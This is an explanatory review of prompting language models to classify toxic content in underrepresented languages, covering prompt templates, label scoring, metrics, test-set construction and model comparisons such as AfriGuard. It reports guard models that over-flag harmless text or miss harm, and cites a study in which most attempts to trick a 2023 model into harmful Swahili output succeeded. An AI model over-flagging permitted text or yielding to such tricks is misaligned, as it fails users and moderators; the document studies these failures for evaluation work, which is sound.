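# Prompting large language models to classify toxic content in languages with little pretraining data

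## What a prompted classifier is and which languages are underrepresented

Toxic content classification means sorting texts, such as news comments or social media posts, into those that are hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful and those that are acceptable. Platforms use it to choose which texts human moderators review, and researchers use it to estimate how much abuse a platform carries. The standard tool is a trained classifier, a fairly small model that learns from thousands of texts labelled by people. English has many such labelled datasets, but Hausa (spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger), Twi (Ghana) and Tigrinya (Eritrea and northern Ethiopia) have few. Making more is slow and unpleasant because people have to read and label abuse.

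A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, that labels a text by following a written instruction instead of being trained for the task. Researchers took up this approach for hate speech in 2023 because labelled data was lacking. *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) tested it on eight datasets in three languages and found that recent models could match or beat trained classifiers, though the result depended heavily on the model and the prompt. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) was also motivated by the cost of labels, but used an algorithm to learn the prompt from labelled examples while the model stayed fixed.

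A language with few labelled examples usually has little text of any kind on the web, so the model that is supposed to make up for the missing labels was also pretrained on little text in that language.

### From a prompt to a label

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To make a classifier out of this, the user supplies an instruction, a closed set of labels and the text. The instruction and the labels form a template, and a program inserts one text after another into it. Here is a zero-shot prompt, one without labelled examples, for an invented Swahili comment that means "Be quiet, you are a fool":

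```
Label the comment as TOXIC or ACCEPTABLE. A comment is toxic
if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or a group.
Answer with one word.
```

Comment: Nyamaza, wewe ni mjinga.
Label:
```

The few-shot version puts some labelled comments in front, here "Thanks for this news" and "Stop your foolishness":

```
Label the comment as TOXIC or ACCEPTABLE. A comment is toxic
if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or a group.
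Answer with one word.
```

Comment: Asante kwa habari hii.
Label: ACCEPTABLE

Comment: Acha upumbavu wako.
Label: TOXIC

Comment: Nyamaza, wewe ni mjinga.
Label:
```

Nothing inside the model changes between the two. The examples only lengthen the text from which it predicts the next token.

The simpler way to get a label is to have the model generate text, one token at a time, and use a program to check whether the result matches a label. In *AFRIGUARD*, a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot requests in ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) restricted the output to SAFE or UNSAFE, turned off random sampling so that the model always chose its most probable token, and cut the output at the first line break. Generation works with any model a user can access, including commercial ones that return only text. Unlike a trained classifier, however, the model may add an explanation,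 invent a third label or refuse to answer. Whoever runs the test has to decide how to count those cases, and that decision affects the score.

The alternative is to compare probabilities and let the model write nothing. The program appends each candidate label to the prompt in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the label's tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

score(label) = log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

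The classifier picks the label with the highest score. If TOXIC has a probability of 0.30 and ACCEPTABLE 0.12, the answer is TOXIC, even though the model put the remaining 0.58 on other words. This method always produces an answer, and the gap between the scores can serve as a rough measure of confidence on which a moderator can set a threshold. However, it needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or limit. A label that splits into more tokens can also score lower simply because its score is the product of more numbers below one.

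The AfriGuard study also used this method, comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. But Azime and colleagues had trained one small model to start every answer with a formatting tag, so for that model they measured these probabilities at a position where it would have written neither word.

Whoever builds a prompted classifier has to choose the words that stand for the classes, called label words or verbalizers. He et al. mapped toxic and non-toxic to "Yes" and "No", while Plaza-del-Arco et al. tested different verbalizers.

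### Which languages count as underrepresented

Models learn a language mostly in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict the next token of a vast body of text. Developers of commercial models seldom publish how much of that text is in Hausa or Twi, so researchers use public proxies, usually a language's share of Common Crawl, an open web archive from which many pretraining collections draw. A common convention treats a language as underrepresented if its share is below 0.1%. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) gives shares of 43.8% for English, 0.21% for Croatian, 0.09% for Latvian and 0.004% for Maltese, which puts Latvian and Maltese below the threshold even though both are official languages of the European Union. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) reports that about 100 languages have shares under 0.1%, including more than 40 under 0.01%.

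A language's share of Common Crawl is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Common Crawl counts each web page under its primary language, using an automatic detector that covers 160 languages. Languages outside those 160 have no recorded share, and a thread that mixes Hausa with English counts towards only one of the two.

The other measure of underrepresentation is corpus size. The AfriGuard paper lists how much text each of its languages has in MADLAD-400, a large multilingual web corpus: about 2,400 MB for Swahili, 630 MB for Hausa, 25 MB for Twi and 5 MB for Wolof, the main language of Senegal. Swahili has 480 times as much text as Wolof, yet both are regularly grouped together as "low-resource African languages". The number of speakers is a poor guide to corpus size. Oromo, with 37 million speakers, has 88 MB, while Shona, with 11 million, has 266 MB.

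How languages rank by amount of text depends on the corpus. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) pooled three collections and got 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili and 0.5 billion of Hausa. The Wikipedia text used in *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) has more Hausa (108 MB) than Swahili (54 MB). *The African Languages Lab* (2025) also gathered more Hausa than Swahili, and it found 0.92 billion tokens of Tigrinya, which has only about 1 MB in that Wikipedia text. Raw sizes probably also overstate how much usable text the smallest languages have, since their web text tends to be of lower quality, according to earlier audits cited in *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026).

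Researchers disagree about whether Swahili is low-resource. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, note that studies using the 0.1% line class both Swahili and Hausa as low-resource. They call Swahili mid-resource because developers will find more curated datasets in it, and in their audit of safety datasets it fell between Hausa and French on most counts. The 0.1% line is based on the amount of pretraining text, which matters more for a prompted classifier than the number of labelled datasets. This favours classing Swahili as low-resource here, but a good score in Swahili is still weak evidence that a classifier will work in Twi.

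It is weaker still when the test language is Serbian or Hindi, as it is in many papers with "low-resource" in the title. Croatian, a close relative of Serbian, has twice the cut-off share, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) places Hindi between 0.1% and 1% of Common Crawl. Hindi would count as underrepresented under the measure used in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), share of websites, because it has only 0.04%. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 computational linguistics papers and found 4,789 that called a language low-resource or something similar. The label covered 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers, so it is safer to look up the language than to rely on the label.

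### Why little pretraining text might hurt

There is good evidence, at least from other tasks, that models do worse in languages with less text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well OpenAI's GPT-4o performed in 14 African languages with the amount of text each has in FineWeb2, another web corpus. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though the report cautions that 14 languages is a small sample. Massoud and Ahmadi covered far more languages, but they counted how many corpora include each language, not how much text those corpora hold. That count correlated at 0.60 with performance on reading comprehension, but at only 0.27 with performance on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Neither study tested toxic content or showed what causes the correlations.

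Tokenization is the mechanism with the most quantitative evidence. Developers build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text, so common English words get a token each, while words from a language that is rare in the sample break into fragments. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) examined ten popular models and reports that a sentence in such a language generally takes several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. This raises the price of every call and leaves less room for few-shot examples.

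Splitting words into more tokens may also make the answers worse, but this is less settled. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy tended to fall as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. The relationship remained significant in 12 of them after correction for multiple tests, and in those each extra token per word went with a loss of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But the languages that need more tokens per word also have little training data, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two.

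Other work suggests that poor tokenization is partly a symptom of scarce pretraining data. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews controlled training experiments that varied the tokenizer, in which tokens per word did not always predict the results. *The Assistant Persona* included both tokens per word and Common Crawl share in one regression over 30 languages, and Common Crawl share kept most of its predictive power. That regression predicted a measure of the model's internal activity, so its result applies to labelling only by analogy. Researchers have measured the long token sequences, and the extra cost follows from them. It is a reasonable guess that they also make toxicity labels less accurate. The harm may be greatest where people misspell insults on purpose or mix scripts, since *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual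 Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes vocabularies of word fragments as brittle under those conditions.

Most speakers of these languages would probably offer missing slang as the explanation. If a slur, or one town's insulting nickname for another, never appeared in a model's pretraining text, the model has no basis for recognising it. This is hard to doubt when a term is entirely absent, but the size of the effect in ordinary cases is hard to estimate. Measuring it would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text contained the terms, and none of the studies above did this.

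Safety training is another possible cause. After pretraining, developers adjust a model using human judgements about which answers are acceptable. Dan and colleagues report that this data comes mostly from a few well-resourced languages. They also argue that models used to detect toxicity rely on norms learned at this stage, which may not suit other languages. However, the direct evidence is about which requests chatbots will answer. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which about 83% of attempts to trick a 2023 model into harmful output in Swahili succeeded. They also cite a 2026 replication in which newer models had largely closed this safety gap for single messages. A model can be poor at refusing harmful requests in Swahili but good at labelling toxic content, or the reverse, so this explanation remains conjecture for classification.

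### Posts, requests and kinds of harm

Much of the recent evidence on African languages comes from a related task, judging whether a request to a chatbot is dangerous to fulfil. This is easy to confuse with moderation, which involves judging whether something a person wrote to other people is toxic. AfriGuard covers chatbot requests. One of its unsafe items contains no insults but asks for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency's office in Goma. The safe version, built on the same scenario, asks how to register a charity there.

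The same text can get opposite labels in the two tasks. One AfriGuard template defines a safe prompt as one that does not "request or facilitate harmful, illegal, or policy-violating content". Under that definition, the Swahili comment in the example above could reasonably be labeled safe, because it requests nothing. A high score on AfriGuard is therefore indirect evidence of how well a model classifies posts. The same applies to results from guard models, which developers train to label content as safe or unsafe, often for chatbot traffic.

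Hate speech, abuse and general harm also need to be distinguished. Hate speech is usually defined as an attack on people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnicity or a religion. Abuse is insulting or degrading language whether or not a group is involved, so "you are a fool" is abusive but not hateful. General harm is much broader. Of AfriGuard's ten categories of harm, one covers hate, harassment and discrimination together, and others include fraud, privacy violations and plagiarism. AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages, labels posts as hate, abusive or neutral, while He and colleagues merged hateful and offensive posts into a single toxic class. Merging makes the task easier in one respect, because the classifier doesn't have to separate hate from abuse, which requires understanding who the target is and why.

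### Counting the errors

Suppose a prompted classifier labels 1,000 posts, of which 100 are toxic according to native speakers.

| | Classifier answers TOXIC | Classifier answers ACCEPTABLE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 toxic posts | 60 | 40 (missed harm) |
| 900 acceptable posts | 90 (over-flagging) | 810 |

Precision is the fraction of flagged posts that are toxic, here 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the fraction of toxic posts that the classifier flags, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the fraction of acceptable posts that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 0.10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which here is 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so flagging every post would not give a high F1 here.

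Precision depends on how common toxic posts are in the test set. With 500 toxic and 500 acceptable posts, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.86. He et al. balanced their classification datasets this way. Balancing makes methods easier to compare, but the resulting precision is a misleading forecast of what share of flags will be correct on a real platform.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The acceptable class scores 0.93 here, and macro F1 is 0.70. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which gives the same classifier 0.88. The difference matters most for a classifier that labels every post ACCEPTABLE. It gets 90% of these posts right and has a weighted F1 of 0.85, but its macro F1 is 0.47 and its recall on toxic posts is zero. AfriGuard reports weighted F1, which is almost the same as macro F1 on its task because its safe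 and unsafe requests are nearly equal in number by design. The two averages can differ widely on a collection of real posts, where most are harmless.

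## Building a test set in the target language

Few ready-made toxicity tests exist for languages below the 0.1% line. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 benchmarks spanning 219 languages and found only about 25 dataset-language pairings that test safety or toxicity, nearly all in better-resourced languages. That count apparently leaves out AfriHate, which alone covers 15 African languages, but tests for low-resource languages are still scarce. Someone who wants to know whether a prompted classifier works in Twi will probably have to collect and label Twi posts, or closely check how somebody else did so.

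### Writing the policy

The policy defining which texts count as toxic comes first because annotators will apply it and the prompt will later include it. The hardest part is usually deciding which groups it protects. AfriHate treats attacks on people for their politics as hate. In its Tigrinya tweets, annotators marked politics as the target 2,251 times and ethnicity 573 times. Under a policy limited to race, religion, gender and the like, most of that hate would be labeled ordinary abuse.

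Two test sets for the same country can use different definitions of hate. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) asked two local experts per country to derive protected groups from national legislation. Its list for Singapore includes a combined category of gender and sexual orientation. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also started from Singapore's laws and guidelines, but concluded that sexuality is not a protected trait there and classed attacks on it as insults. The same sentence can therefore be labelled hate in one test set and an insult in the other, and a classifier that faithfully follows one policy will lose points on the test set that uses the other.

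### Gathering the texts

Most posts are harmless, so annotators who label a random sample spend a lot of time to find few toxic texts. In a small language, even collecting the sample is hard. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from 2012 to 2023, while academics could still download millions a month for free. Twitter's interface supported only two of their 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. They searched by keyword, hashtag, user account and location, which also brought in tweets in neighbouring languages. Existing language detectors performed poorly on tweets that mix languages or use a second script, so the team trained its own and asked annotators to mark any tweets in other languages that it missed.

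The keywords came from native speakers, existing lexicons and social media influencers, whose followers submitted insults through an anonymous form. A pilot round in Hausa still returned mostly neutral tweets, which the team attributed to words whose meaning varies by region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A search for it returns both greetings and abuse, and the right label may depend on where the writer and the annotator come from. A test set for a Nigerian platform would need annotators from both regions and a rule for resolving their disagreements.

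Muhammad and colleagues added a pre-selection step in eight languages, including Hausa and Twi. Annotators searched separate pools of tweets for those that looked hateful or abusive, and several people then labelled the selected tweets. The table shows the result for five languages and the agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected from random labelling and 1 is perfect agreement.

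| Language | Hate | Abusive | Neutral | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 7,708 | 9,410 | 0.55 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 1,070 | 1,062 | 0.46 |
| Hausa | 343 | 2,336 | 3,965 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 2,655 | 2,074 | 0.68 |
| Twi | 443 | 3,278 | 180 | 0.75 |

Twi speakers gathered all the Twi tweets by hand, partly from public figures known for posting abuse, and 95% of the collection is hateful or abusive. The test split has 698 tweets, at least 100 of them neutral. Muhammad and colleagues score hateful, abusive and neutral tweets as separate classes, which exposes a classifier that flags every tweet. Anyone who merges hate and abuse into one toxic class should know that such a classifier could still reach an F1 of 0.92 on this split.

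A sensible way to address this problem is to build the test set in two parts. Keyword searches and pre-selection supply enough toxic texts to measure recall. A random sample of at least a few hundred ordinary posts gives a realistic false positive rate. Measured recall will probably still be somewhat too high, because keyword searches find listed insults but miss new or veiled ones.

### Annotators and their agreement

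Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have hardly any workers who speak these languages. Muhammad and colleagues instead recruited and trained native speakers, with a lead for each language to check quality. The number of annotators ranged from three to eleven, and the majority vote decided the final label. In seven languages the same three people labelled everything, so the "correct" answers are only their judgement. If three annotators for Hausa all came from the north, they would label *aboki* neutral every time, with no disagreement to reveal the bias.

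Annotator agreement ran from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These scores depend partly on how the tweets were chosen, so they don't rank the languages by label quality alone. The eight languages with pre-selection average about 0.73 and the other seven about 0.58. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that filtering raised agreement in Hausa and Zulu, and that collecting likely abuse by hand did the same in Kinyarwanda and Twi. The same annotators might agree less on a random sample of posts.

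Onuoha and colleagues instead interpret low agreement as a sign that the categories do not match distinctions the community makes. Their main example is a set of Kenyan passages that local fact-checkers graded as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, with agreement of only 0.13. Their interpretation seems right for a graded scale designed for several countries, but it cannot fully explain low agreement, since AfriHate's three labels produced agreement scores of both 0.46 and 0.81.

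Low agreement is a reason to revisit the policy. Annotators label a small batch, discuss their disagreements, clarify the definitions and try again. In one Swahili set of political hate speech that Onuoha and colleagues reviewed, agreement rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds. Each round exposes people to more abuse, and the makers of one Hausa dataset did not measure agreement because they wanted to spare their annotators this exposure. This is defensible, but it leaves the labels unchecked in a language where few outsiders could check them. Keeping each annotator's labels as well as the majority label, as AfriHate does, is useful because a split vote may indicate that the text is open to two readings.

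### Splitting the data and counting toxic texts

The development split is for trying out choices such as prompt wordings, few-shot examples and thresholds. The test split should stay untouched until those choices are final, because if the best of 20 prompts were picked on the test texts, luck would inflate its score. A prompted classifier needs no training data, so a small collection can go almost entirely into these two splits. Copies and near-copies of a post must stay in the same split, as must cases made from the same sentence pattern.

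AfriHate is divided into training, development and test splits, and the rarest classes have barely enough examples for all three. Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 examples of every class in each language's test split. Yoruba has only 150 hateful tweets, which leaves at most 50 for training and development.

Is 100 enough? Suppose a classifier catches 70% of the toxic texts in a test set. If p is the measured recall and n the number of toxic texts, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

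p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 40 toxic texts, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 0.14.

| Toxic texts in the test set | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 56% to 84% |
| 100 | 70 | 61% to 79% |
| 400 | 280 | 65.5% to 74.5% |

With 40 toxic texts, the result is compatible with a classifier that misses almost half of the abuse and with one that misses a sixth. Adding acceptable posts doesn't narrow this range, because only the toxic texts count. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many toxic texts, and if 2% of posts are toxic, a random sample would need 20,000 posts to supply 400 toxic ones. The main reason to use keyword searches and pre-selection, despite the bias they introduce, is to avoid needing such a large sample.

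The formula assumes that the texts are independent and the labels correct, so the true uncertainty is usually larger. Published intervals can also be too narrow. Chua and colleagues report F1 scores on 1,341 texts with intervals of about 0.1 points either way, but two or three points would be realistic. Their intervals probably measure the uncertainty in the average score across repeated resamples of the data, not the spread of the resampled scores.

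### Native posts, translations and functional tests

Posts originally written in the target language are the best guide to how a classifier will perform on a platform, because they contain the slang, spelling and language mixing found there. They are also the slowest to collect, and may include few examples of rare harms. Most builders of multilingual tests translate from English instead. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each pairing of a dataset with a language, and found that 56% used translations and 36% used native texts. Translation makes languages easy to compare because each gets the same items, but the insults come from English rather than the target language.

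Translation can also wash the toxicity out. Models soften rude text because of their safety filters, and they mistranslate slang. Chua and colleagues tried to prevent this in RabakBench, which carries 1,341 texts in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They first held workshops where language professionals settled on translations of 20 texts per language:

1. Annotators chose among three machine translations or wrote their own.
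2. They shortlisted up to two versions of each text.
3. They picked one.

The Malay group kept only two of 20 machine translations, largely because the models used standard spelling, which people do not use in casual writing. For each remaining text, a program put the 10 to 20 most similar examples into a prompt that told the model not to soften the tone.

To check the translations, the team had the model translate its output back into Singlish and measured how close the result was to the original. Native speakers also rated 200 translations per language from 1 to 5. The two checks gave opposite results for Tamil, which had the highest back-translation score of the three languages but by far the lowest human rating, 2.49. The workshop's own Tamil translations got 3.30. In Malay, machine and workshop translations scored about the same. Tamil's back-translation score was probably high because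 the same model translated in both directions and could recover the original from its own odd wording. Only two people rated the Tamil, so the exact figure is uncertain, but back-translation clearly can't replace native readers.

RabakBench's translations keep the labels of the Singlish originals. If a Tamil translation loses the insult, it is still labeled toxic, and a classifier that correctly accepts it is marked as having missed a harm. These labeling errors can't explain the worst results. WildGuard, a guard model, had an F1 of 79% in Singlish and 2% in Tamil, while another, Qwen3Guard, reached 83% on the same Tamil texts. The good scores also need careful interpretation, because 76.6% of the items are unsafe. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 87%, which matches the best result of any of the 13 systems in any language.

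Functional tests are short cases that each check one ability, such as recognising a threat or telling a slur from a quotation of one. SEAHateCheck adapts an English suite called HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 functional tests and 655 sentence templates per language. Models drafted the translations, and two native translators per language corrected or replaced them. Ng and colleagues then filled the templates with the names of local groups. One harmless Tagalog template means "We respect [group]", and a classifier that flags it is reacting to the name of the group. Three native speakers checked each case in a sample of 16,415, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and saw no quality problem.

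They tested 12 models without further training. Most did well on open threats and slurs. The models scored lowest on counter-speech, where someone quotes or mentions a hateful statement to condemn it, and they also struggled with negated hate. (Slang is listed as the hardest area in the paper's abstract, but counter-speech has the lowest scores in its breakdown by test.) Training on hate speech data from social media helped with counter-speech, though several models stayed below chance. In these errors, the models flag acceptable posts as hateful, which on a platform would affect people who object to abuse.

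Average F1 was 78% in Vietnamese, 74% in Indonesian, 71% in Thai and 67% in Tagalog. The four strongest models, however, did worst in Thai. OpenAI's o3 did best in every language, with 80% in Thai and 89% in Indonesian. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the pattern of failures is more useful than the scores.

Functional tests show what goes wrong, but not how often it will happen on a platform, because the designers decide how many cases of each kind to include. SEAHateCheck takes its sentence patterns from English and mostly avoids mixing languages, although people in the region often mix them online. Ng and colleagues had a model write 19,802 more colloquial cases, but when native speakers checked 100 per language, only 72% passed. Fewer than half of the Indonesian cases they checked tested the intended ability.

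Results on native posts should count most in a decision about deployment. Functional tests take little effort to add and help explain the errors. Translated items are mainly useful for comparing languages or for covering kinds of harm where no native data exists.

### What already exists in Hausa, Swahili and French

A language can appear in many datasets and still lack native data, as Onuoha and colleagues showed in a 2026 audit. They examined 25 language slices, each consisting of one language's part of one dataset: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice they filled in the same 31 fields, including who wrote the texts, who labelled them and whether anyone can download them. They checked the answers against the methods section and language-specific tables in the dataset's paper, then against the repository and, where possible, the released files.

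They looked for six kinds of gap:

- **Origin:** a description that suggests native writing when the texts are machine translations.
- **Agreement:** no agreement figure for the language in question. Only 6 of the 25 slices had one.
- **Access:** data that is closed, unlicensed or incomplete. The paper for one Hausa set describes 986 items, but the release contained 300.
- **Kinds of harm:** categories that the collection covers but the slice does not.
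- **Re-use:** the same texts under several names. AfriHate's Swahili part re-labels tweets from three older collections, and another team merged the same three into a set of 101,014 items.
- **Measured quality:** a lower score for one language within a single project, as with the Hausa translations in a benchmark called UbuntuGuard.

Hausa datasets were the worst for access and origin, and French datasets were the best. Swahili datasets were the worst for re-use, so a classifier that does well on two of them may have been tested on much of the same data twice.

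The most serious finding is that neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native data for self-harm or sexual content. For self-harm in Hausa, Onuoha and colleagues didn't even find translated data. People often talk about these subjects in euphemisms that translated English sentences won't reproduce, so a classifier's recall on them in these languages is essentially unknown. A team that needs either category has to write its own examples with native speakers, ideally with advice from people who do crisis work.

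In the audit, one person graded each slice, nobody measured how closely a second grader would agree, and the search was not exhaustive. It is still fairly safe to conclude that there is no native self-harm data, since a single well-known dataset would disprove it.

### Test data in the pretraining text

Once a test set is on the web, developers may collect it as training data, and a model can then score well from memory. This is more serious when a file holds both texts and labels, because a model trained only on the original tweets hasn't been given the labels. AfriHate's texts, labels and insult lists are all public.

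Translating a public test set doesn't remove the risk of contamination. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), four models trained on Arabic versions of benchmark questions all improved on the English originals of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. One standard leakage check gave a strong signal for only one model, and another did worse than chance. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports a similar effect in machine translation, where a model trained on a public test set also improved on language pairs it had not seen. Neither study involved toxicity, but SEAHateCheck's templates come from an English suite that has been public since 2021, so the same risk applies to it.

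If the pretraining text is open, the simplest way to check for leaked test items is to search it. According to *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-3 team counted a test item as leaked if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. That rule suits long passages, but SEAHateCheck's cases average about ten words, so most are too short to trigger it. Requiring fewer matching words would flag common phrases. *Gaperon* (2025) ran into both problems when it searched an index of open training data for exam questions. It missed copies with different formatting and flagged uninformative matches.

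For closed models, evidence of memorisation has to come from the model's behaviour. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven recent models in two ways. In the first, another model paraphrases each test item nine times, and a clear drop in score on the paraphrases suggests memorisation. This method flagged 68% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older benchmark, and 21% on AfriMGSM, a set of maths problems in African languages, but 2% or less on several newer benchmarks. In the second, the model has to pick the original item from among slightly altered copies.

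Both methods are less reliable in languages with little pretraining data, because a model has to write the paraphrases and the altered copies. In Amharic, the copies differed from the original by only about 6%, too little to separate them reliably. A low leakage figure in such a language may therefore only reflect a poorly made quiz. A paraphrased insult may also no longer be an insult. Native speakers would have to write or check the paraphrases.

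Keeping some of the test data private is safer. *HateModerate* (2023), an English hate speech test, dropped items that might have been in the training data of the classifiers it evaluated, but could not check this for OpenAI's and Google's systems, whose training data was secret. A team working in Twi or Hausa can collect a few hundred posts written after the model's training data ends, avoid uploading them to any public site, and use a provider that does not train on what customers send. If the model scores much lower on these posts than on the public set, one likely reason is that the public set leaked into its training data. Another is slang newer than the model, which native speakers can usually spot.

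## Choosing the model

The choice of model seems to matter more in underrepresented languages than in well-resourced ones. The readiness report by Azime and colleagues gives average scores for several models on language identification, topic classification and reading comprehension. In the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B averaged 89.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 93.1%. In African languages they averaged 61.4% and 77.5%, a gap of about 16 points. Someone who compared the two models only in French might reasonably pick the cheaper one without realizing how much worse it could perform in Hausa.

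None of those tasks involves toxic content. AfriGuard, published in October 2026, is the broadest recent comparison on toxic content, but it covers requests to chatbots rather than posts.

### How AfriGuard compares models

Azime and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 write scenarios set in particular African countries, then two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. They used Google Translate to translate the requests into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and native speakers reviewed and corrected the translations. Each language has between 982 and 1,000 test requests, based on about 250 scenarios that do not appear in the training data. Every request also exists in English, which makes it easy to measure how much a model's performance drops when only the language changes.

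The team ran most models with five prompt templates and averaged the scores, but used only one template for paid models to save money, so a paid model's score depends on a single wording. They also switched off reasoning, the working-out that many recent models do before answering, wherever they could. A user who can afford reasoning might get better labels than the team did.

Half of the requests are safe, so guessing at random would give a weighted F1 of about 50, and giving every request the same label would give 33.

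Closed commercial models did well on the safe/unsafe task, with far fewer false positives and false negatives than guard models, and the stronger ones kept much of their English performance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the team ran through an online service, as with the closed models, scored about 15 points lower than it did in English.

The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, with an average of 90.6. Its developers took a Qwen model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and continued its pretraining on text in African languages. The four-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, but this is not a reason to choose it, because it started from an English score of only 41.8 in the paper's fine-tuning experiments and was poor in both.

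Guard models did worst, even though many are built to judge requests to chatbots. Nearly half scored 53.1 or less, barely better than chance. ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model from Google, scored 53.1 and beat the 27-billion-parameter version. Tiny Aya Earth, a small general-purpose model from Cohere, scored 75.5 before any training on AfriGuard.

Guard models may score poorly partly because they learn a fixed policy, but their training data is probably the larger problem. AfriGuard's guidelines classify "How to lie convincingly?" and "How to bypass paywalls?" as unsafe, and a guard model trained on a narrower list of harms would let both through in any language. That difference in policy would lower the English scores too, yet the guard models' scores dropped sharply between English and the African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) describes most guard models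 as built around Western norms and well-resourced languages. Azime and colleagues trained a classifier of 270 million parameters on their own data, and it competed with models up to 30 times its size, though its training requests were much like those in the test.

How well a chatbot answers in a language is a poor guide to how well it labels text in that language. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how safely ten models answered the requests. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, the best open model at labelling, scored 55.1 out of 100 in African languages, behind Google's Gemma 4 31B at 68.5. A model can understand Wolof well enough to label requests without being fluent enough to write a sensible refusal.

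### Missed harm and over-flagging

Two guard models with the same F1 can fail in opposite ways. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm in African languages, and the other guard models mostly over-flagged. A guard model that catches only 25% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would have a weighted F1 of 54, the same as one that catches 95% and wrongly flags 75%. The first would let most abuse through unnoticed, and the second would quickly overwhelm moderators with harmless posts.

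WildGuard misses unsafe content in Tamil as well as in African languages, with a near-zero F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts. Among the open general-purpose models in AfriGuard, the weaker a model was overall, the more it tended to over-flag. This suggests that a weak model tends to call a request unsafe when it doesn't understand it. AfriGuard can't confirm this, and one of its five templates tells the model to prefer UNSAFE when in doubt.

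A guard model that flags too much can still score well on some benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested four older guard models. One of them, Aegis-Defensive, scored 67.6 in English and 73.1 in other languages on XSafety, a dataset that contains only unsafe items and so does not penalize false alarms. On another dataset that included safe items, the same model had a high false positive rate in low-resource languages. Anyone comparing guard models needs to see their results on acceptable text before trusting a high score.

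Over-flagging is sometimes fairly easy to fix. If a model gives toxic texts higher scores than acceptable ones but its threshold is too low, raising the threshold using the development split will help. Changing the threshold won't help if the model gives both kinds of text similar scores. F1 at a single threshold doesn't distinguish these cases, so the label probabilities are worth checking where the model provides them.

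### Sorting harm into ten categories

AfriGuard's second task is to assign each request to one of ten categories of harm, and even the best models score in the fifties. The paper's main text is inconsistent about the exact scores, putting every closed and guard model below 55.1 and, in the same sentence, two of them near 58.9. In the clearer breakdown by category, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 both average 54% and Gemini 3.6 Flash averages 50%, counting each category equally. No guard model averaged more than 33%, and many were below 10%. Sunflower, a 27-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, reached 55% in those languages and 58% in English, but those are weighted F1 scores and not strictly comparable with the others.

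The averages combine very different scores across categories. Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 85% on intellectual property, and political manipulation and privacy were also among the easier categories. No model exceeded 33% on systemic risks, such as infrastructure sabotage, or 17% on "ethical and moral risk".

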